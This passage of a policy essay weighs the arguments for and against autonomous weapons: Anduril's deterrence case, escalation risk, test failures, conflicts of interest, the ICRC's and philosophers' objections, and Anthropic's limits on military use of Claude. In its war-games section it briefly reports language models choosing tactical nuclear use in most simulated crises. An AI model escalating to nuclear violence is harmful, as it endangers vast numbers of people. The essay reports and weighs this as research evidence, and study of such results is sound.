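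The argument behind the two stories goes roughly like this:

1. Countries go to war only when they disagree about who would win. Putin invaded Ukraine because he believed he could win.
2. China might believe the same about Taiwan, because the United States has too few weapons and China has 232 times its shipbuilding capacity.
3. The United States cannot match China with crewed ships and aircraft, but it could mass-produce cheap autonomous weapons.
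4. If China sees that it would lose, it will not attack.
5. Authoritarian states will build these weapons anyway, and they will not share American ethical concerns.

The shortage of munitions seems real. In the Hoover interview, a year after the TED talk, Luckey said that the United States had just depleted its stockpiles. But a shortage is a reason to make more weapons of any kind, and Luckey also wants to buy more Tomahawks, an old design of cruise missile. Brose (2024), then Anduril's chief strategy officer, made the industrial part of the case to Congress in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*. He argued that the American defence industry had helped deter war for decades but had failed to keep up.

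Luckey wants autonomous ships because the United States could never find enough sailors for the navy he has in mind, which would have a thousand ships or more. Many of the ships would have small crews. Others would have no crew and could be stored in a giant wrapper full of argon gas until a war began. He thinks such changes would take about five years to become useful, and the really interesting ones would take ten. His plan for the navy is therefore mostly a plan for deterring wars in the 2030s, although he had said at TED that the technology was "available today".

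His theory of why wars start also raises a problem for his weapons. If countries fight because they disagree about who would win, then weapons that nobody has seen in a major war could make disagreement more likely. Chinese planners can count American destroyers from space, but they cannot judge a drone's software that way, and Anduril boasts that it can update its weapons "at the speed of code". The company also has a second showroom that only governments can visit. A secret weapon may help win a war, but it can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes that it works.

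Luckey's claim that authoritarian states will build the same weapons also conflicts with his second scenario, in which the Chinese attack with much the same forces as in the first and only the defenders have the new drones. If he is right, China would have them too. The United States might still need its own to avoid falling behind, which is a serious argument, but the result could be an arms race that leaves both sides about as confident of winning as before.

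Autonomous weapons could also make it easier for leaders to choose war, because fewer of their own people would die. Luckey told Hoover that America does not have "another D-Day" in it, even for a just cause, and said it should stop being the "world police" and become the "world gun store" for countries willing to defend themselves. But he also says that Lattice could let the United States deploy millions of weapons without risking millions of lives. A president with that option would face less public reluctance. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, where the United States did not want to send many troops, are a partial precedent.

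### Escalation at machine speed

The drones in Luckey's second scenario work because they respond within seconds. Critics worry that this speed leaves leaders no time to stop a clash from growing. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears of "flash wars" and of autonomous weapons acting so fast that they escalate a crisis by accident.

Peter Robinson, the Hoover interviewer, quoted Henry Kissinger's warning to Luckey. Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had said that nobody can tell exactly what will happen when AI fighter planes on both sides interact. Luckey fundamentally disagreed. He said Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots, which make things up and answer differently each time, whereas the AI that flies a fighter is radically different. Engineers, he said, can build "formally verifiable software", whose behaviour they can prove mathematically, and it will respond the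 same way every time.

This is a good answer to the fear that a single aircraft will do something random, but Kissinger was talking about two aircraft. Each program can be perfectly predictable to the people who wrote it and still surprise the enemy, who has never seen the code. Neither side can test its program against the other's before the war. A proof also covers only what its authors specified, and a program that responds the same way every time will make the same mistake in every aircraft that carries it.

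RAND, an American research organisation, looked at this problem early. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, found that machine decisions could lead to unintended escalation. The researchers attributed this risk to the speed of the decisions, differences in how machines and people "understand" a situation, and everyone's inexperience with such systems. They recommended wargaming more scenarios and assessing how likely each new system was to cause escalation.

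More recent games have come closer to Luckey's scenario. In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution had congressional-style staffers and China specialists play senior Chinese officers in a crisis over Taiwan. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an account by one of the players, describes how an AI-enabled defensive system helped push the two countries close to all-out war. But the organisers had scripted the story, so the game is better evidence of how people might react to such a crisis than of how likely one is.

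Garlauskas (2026), in *Aquatic Tiger*, reports on an Atlantic Council game about whether long-range underwater drones could help the United States deter or counter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The drones did well at surveillance before the conflict, at dealing with mines and at attacking in swarms at chokepoints. But they were vulnerable in the shallow, narrow waters of the Taiwan Strait, which an invasion fleet would have to cross. Garlauskas judged that large numbers of drones would be useful but not decisive. This supports buying some, but it falls far short of supporting Luckey's story, in which the invasion fails before it reaches the beach.

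The most alarming results come from war games in which AI plays the leaders. Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three language models against each other in 21 simulated crises, and they used at least one tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them, according to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026). But in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers at first avoided war. Neither result is strong evidence about Anduril's weapons, since Luckey could fairly reply that a language model playing a president is very different from the software that steers a drone.

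The games suggest that accidental escalation is a real risk, but we can't tell from them how large it is, or whether it outweighs the wars that more weapons might deter. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on whether each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Cheap drones may have little effect on that ability.

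### Crashes, jamming and a fire

Anduril's weapons also have to work. In late November 2025, two news organisations published accounts of failures. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) took its title from the company's own words. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* lists its main findings:

- More than a dozen drone boats failed during a Navy exercise off California in May 2025, and sailors warned of safety violations and possible deaths.
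- A mechanical problem damaged the engine of the Fury, Anduril's unmanned fighter, in a ground test that summer.
- A test of an anti-drone interceptor in August started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.
- Soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that Altius attack drones crashed and missed their targets, and stopped using them in 2024.

Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* added that two Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests that November, one after diving 8,000 feet. Anduril had also sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war, and the first model struggled there. According to a person with direct knowledge, the company had misunderstood how Russian jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. This matters for Luckey's argument about jamming because a drone that needs no pilot may still need a satellite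 signal to navigate.

Prior told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that failures were a natural and intentional part of testing. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said it runs thousands of tests a year and had fixed the software fault that left several boats needing a tow to shore. It admitted that Altius and Ghost had struggled early on in Ukraine, where jamming cut the hit rates of many drones to 10 or 15%, but said a redesigned Ghost had since done better. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's co-founder and chief executive, told Semafor that established companies were trying to "knock us down a peg".

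The defence of testing is reasonable, since a company that never crashed a prototype would probably be learning too slowly. It is less convincing for Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones. Some evidence also favours Anduril. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with its more recent Altius drones. In June 2026 the US Air Force gave Anduril one of two contracts to build the service's first drone wingmen (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). By September Anduril's Fury had flown alongside F-35s (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*).

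Almost all of this concerns whether the machines fly, float and reach their targets. The claim about civilians depends on how often the software would pick a civilian target, and neither the failures nor the successes measure that.

### A salesman's argument

"Don't trust me," Luckey told the Hoover audience, after pointing out that he makes billions of dollars selling weapons to the government. He suggested asking the people in the military who have to use the weapons, such as the Air Force unit that flies the Fury. The unit's members know far more than most critics about how the aircraft behaves, but they would not be the people hit by mistake, and they may want the programme to succeed.

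His interest does not make his arguments wrong, but it matters more now that he is helping to decide what the Pentagon needs. On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced Project Meridian, a study of the technology that American forces will need in future wars. Luckey is directing it with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House, and the findings are due by 28 January 2027 (Stanciuc, *Project Meridian*, 2026). The Pentagon plans to publish a report with a classified annex. In his memo, Hegseth names autonomy, the field in which Anduril sells its products, as one of those that will change war.

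Hegseth said the project was not about new strategies or policies, but a list of capabilities the military must have could be worth a great deal to the companies that make them. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) notes that Anduril could benefit from the recommendations. *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) makes the same complaint about conflicts of interest and extends it to the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth wants to establish by October 2027 with its own purchasing powers. Hegseth suggested that the command would test weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. If it does, civilians nearby could be exposed to them before anyone knows how often the weapons choose the wrong target.

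## The case against: can machines tell targets apart, and should they decide?

The main critics of autonomous weapons want to ban the ones aimed at people and the ones that nobody can properly control or predict. They want to restrict the rest, although the slogan "stop killer robots" suggests a total ban.

### What the critics would ban

Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that prohibits weapons that lack meaningful human control, such as one that could switch to a new type of target mid-mission without anyone's approval. The treaty would also prohibit every weapon that uses sensors to target people, even if a person controls it. Armies could keep other autonomous weapons, as long as users understood the weapon and its surroundings well enough to predict what it would do. Human Rights Watch (2022) asked for much the same.

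The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, has recommended a similar treaty since 2021. It gives the details in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper. Armies could use the weapons that the treaty did not ban only under these conditions:

- The target is military by nature, like a warship, a radar or a missile.
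- The weapon operates for a limited time, in a limited area, and makes a limited number of attacks.
- No civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person can supervise the weapon and switch it off, as far as that is feasible. Otherwise the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

These conditions are so strict that a truck full of artillery shells would not qualify as a target, because a truck is military only while an army uses it for a military purpose.

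A Chinese destroyer, Luckey's example of an unmistakable target, would qualify. It also falls outside the ban on targeting people, which Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) limits to weapons whose target profiles are "intended to represent people". A destroyer's profile represents a ship, even if hundreds of sailors are on board.

The ICRC's proposed treaty would still be a problem for Luckey, because it would bar the weapon from areas with fishing boats, however well the software could recognise them. The ICRC also thinks that weapons which use machine learning are likely to be too unpredictable, and modern image recognition depends on machine learning. This argument is strong for software that keeps learning after launch, but weaker for software that engineers have trained, frozen and tested, because they can at least measure how often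 it goes wrong. A treaty that ignored this difference might ban the best target recognition and leave cruder kinds legal.

The critics also have an answer to Luckey's argument about land mines, because they oppose those too. The ICRC classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and treats them as a precedent. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but most decided this was not enough and in 1997 banned mines designed to go off under a person. Luckey does have a point, though, because the 1997 treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal, including those that cannot tell a school bus from a tank.

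### What the accuracy figures measure

The best-known comparison of people with military AI comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg report on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in drone and satellite images. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are out of date. They also don't show how often Maven mistook something else for a tank, the kind of error that can kill civilians.

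Bloomberg also reported that one targeting officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

In a March 2025 CSIS study of the war in Ukraine, where drones face jamming, Kateryna Bondar reported that software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. With this software, an army needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The software probably also helps civilians a little, since a drone that loses its signal can come down anywhere.

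But the pilot normally picks the target before this software takes over, so neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC would count such a drone as autonomous. The Ukrainian figures measure how well software can follow a truck, so they don't show how well it would choose one.

A fair test of Arkin's or Luckey's claim would measure how often a weapon attacked civilians on ordinary roads while an enemy was trying to fool it, and compare that rate with the rate for people who had the same pictures. Neither Maven's figures nor Ukraine's come from anything close to such a test. Peacetime trials are a poor substitute because, as the ICRC points out, an enemy in war will hack the weapon, feed it false signals and disguise targets.

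### Errors that a better sensor would not fix

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target because its sensors don't detect enough, or even when they work perfectly well. Most of the examples below come from *Robots and respect* (2016), by Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia.

| Error | Example | Would a better sensor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one object for another | A folded umbrella looks like a rifle | Yes |
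| Misjudging what an object is for | An old tank stands in a playground for children to climb on | Not much |
| Misjudging a person's role | A man carries a gun because local custom expects it | Not much |
| Missing that someone is out of the fight | An unconscious soldier looks like one lying in ambush | Sometimes |
| Relying on an old record | A list of military sites includes a building that is now a school | Only if someone or something checks the site again |

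A person's role is especially hard to judge because civilians can be attacked only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, goes through the Red Cross's guidance, under which an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Suppose a man is digging beside a road at night. He may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe. A thermal camera can show that he is digging, but whether he can lawfully be attacked depends on his purpose.

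Old records may have led to a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed about 120 children. The strike took place during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In that war, Maven, now a product of the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

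A person reportedly approved the targets, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, and it isn't evidence of how often such weapons would make mistakes. But it suggests that human approval is a weak safeguard when the approver trusts a bad list. Luckey's supporters might reply that a weapon that checked for children before striking could have broken off the attack. That is possible if the children were visible and the weapon had been programmed to override its orders. A better camera alone would only have made the missile more likely to hit the building on the list.

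Sparrow does not think these problems rule out autonomous weapons everywhere. There are few civilians underwater, and tanks, artillery and military aircraft have distinctive shapes and heat and radar signatures. He accepts that in a closed area a robot might identify such targets more reliably than a person could. In 2016 he was already confident that machines could tell military from civilian vehicles in these settings. The hardest remaining problem is recognizing an enemy who can no longer fight. A warship with its guns destroyed and its whole crew trying to keep it afloat may look the same on radar as one that is about to fire.

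### Asaro on human judgment

Asaro is a philosopher of technology who helped found an international committee against armed autonomous robots. He separates whether a machine could make these decisions well from whether it should make them at all, and his main objection would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes than people.

He bases his argument on courts, where he thinks a program should not replace human judges however well it performed, because people have a right to have someone consider their case and to question whether the rules fit it. He similarly reads the law of war as making it a commander's duty to weigh civilian lives against a military objective, not just to reach the right answer.

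An obvious weakness of this analogy is that a defendant can argue back, but nobody gets a hearing before an air strike, whether a person or a machine selects the target.

Asaro's practical proposal is stronger. He says that if software could distinguish civilians from fighters better than any soldier, armies should give it to soldiers as an adviser. If the weapons were also remotely controlled, armies could get most of the benefits Arkin describes while a human still made the decision. Asaro adds that this person must have enough time, training and information to make a real decision, which an officer who approves a target every 45 seconds may not have.

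A software adviser is less useful when a missile is seconds away, or when jamming has cut the link to the weapon. Insisting on a human decision then may mean having no defence, or a cruder one. A soldier with an adviser could also do worse than the software alone, because he overrules good advice. If human review led to ten civilian deaths where the software would have caused seven, Asaro would still require it, since he wants review even for a process that is measurably better than people. Three more deaths seem a lot to accept for this, and he does not really explain why the victims should prefer it.

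### Sparrow on respect

Sparrow also rejects the idea that it is enough for autonomous weapons to do better than soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. This is true of negligence, but it is less convincing as a rule for choosing weapons. A commander who had to send one of two units into a town should surely send the more careful one, even if it was not perfect.

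His own argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. A soldier who asks whether the man in front of him is a fighter or a civilian treats him as a person, at least minimally, because the soldier recognises that the man might have a right not to be attacked. When a robot chooses the target, nobody asks that question about that particular man.

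But Sparrow then points out that if the robot is just a tool, the commander who launched it is the one who kills, and commanders already kill people they know nothing about. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away usually has no idea who is there.

So Sparrow argues instead from what killing by robot expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead no pain, but we still treat it as a war crime because it shows contempt. He thinks the public's hostility to killer robots means most people see their use in a similar way, as treating human beings like vermin. He admits that this makes the case against the weapons much weaker than critics might like, because it depends on shared attitudes, but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

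Attitudes can change, and a city that autonomous weapons had defended might come to see them differently. The argument would also rule out more weapons than Stop Killer Robots asks to ban. The sailors on Luckey's destroyer are people, and an autonomous torpedo would kill them without anyone having considered them individually. If that is disrespectful, it seems no less so because the software was looking for a hull. A better reason for treating ships differently is accuracy, since ships are much easier to identify than fighters.

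### Two defences

In *The Future of War* (2019), Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis come close to reversing Asaro's conclusion by arguing that once machines can reliably tell fighters from civilians, only machines should fight. They extend Arkin's points about human weakness by arguing that people often make up reasons for their actions afterwards, whereas a robot would follow rules fixed in advance. They use "ethical" in Arkin's narrow sense.

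They go further and suggest that only androids can act ethically, because free action requires a prior reason and people rarely have one. This can't be right as it stands. If people hardly ever act for reasons, then neither do the people who would write the robots' rules. And a neural network doesn't have a reason for its output just because the output always has a cause.

Their policy proposal is more modest. They want a new protocol to the CCW that would prohibit autonomous weapons unless the software contained agreed rules and could judge targets at least as well as a person. This would rule out many of the weapons that the critics want to ban, but unlike the critics' ban, it would allow a machine that met these conditions to target people.

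Erich Riesen made a narrower case in 2022, in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He too assumes weapons that reliably obey the law of war. He argues that armies fighting a just war would have a strong reason to use such weapons, because doing so would spare soldiers the psychological and moral harm of killing. Remote-controlled drones protect their crews from death but not from that harm. He adds that autonomous weapons could eventually make non-lethal warfare possible, which would spare enemy fighters as well as civilians.

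Asaro might answer that killing ought to weigh on someone. Riesen's argument is still a useful reminder that keeping a human in control burdens that human. But both defences assume a level of accuracy that is in dispute, so they apply only if engineers achieve it.

### Who is to blame

In 2015 Stephen Goose, who ran Human Rights Watch's arms division, argued for a ban in the magazine exchange in which Arkin called for a moratorium. Goose had told AI researchers that January, in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that these weapons would be a new method of warfare, not just another type of armament. In April, *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, written mainly by Bonnie Docherty, concluded that in most cases nobody would be legally responsible for an unlawful killing by such a weapon.

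The reasoning is roughly that a court cannot punish a robot. It can punish a commander who deliberately sends one to kill civilians, but the case is harder when the robot kills civilians the commander never meant it to attack. Commanders are responsible for their soldiers' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. With a robot, Foreign Policy In Focus reported, the commander may have lost contact, or the robot may act too fast for anyone to stop it. The programmers probably did not intend the killing either.

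Docherty thinks this would leave victims without justice and future offenders without any reason to hold back. *Holding Killer Robots Accountable* makes the related point that the threat of prosecution cannot deter a machine. This is true but not very important, because courts would be trying to deter the people who launch it.

The ICRC offers one of the best replies, although it wants a treaty. It insists that a person always makes the decision to attack, and that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon. The commander must therefore make sure that any strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, wherever it can operate and for as long as it is active. A commander who sends a truck-hunting weapon into a busy district without knowing how often it mistakes bread vans for army trucks has already failed in that duty.

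If the commander did check, and the weapon hits a van anyway, there may be nobody to punish, just as when a careful soldier makes a reasonable mistake. The responsibility gap is most serious for weapons so unpredictable that checking would not help, and even then we could blame whoever chose to use one. Sparrow, who helped develop the idea of the gap, now accepts that some autonomous weapons have no agency and carry out their commanders' intentions.

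Somebody still has to investigate, and the wait for the Pentagon's findings on Minab shows that an investigation can be slow even when people approved the targets.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, takes a position between Luckey and the campaigners. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to run them, and that the necessary oversight did not exist yet. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

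This objection is mostly about accuracy, so better models could remove it, but not Asaro's. It is also compatible with a lot of military use. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

Luckey responded on X by asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. That is a fair question about power, but it doesn't address whether the models are reliable enough. A government can decide which weapons it wants without every company having to supply them. Luckey and Anthropic may not disagree much about reliability, since Anthropic was talking about models like Claude, and Luckey himself distinguishes chatbots from the software that flies a fighter.
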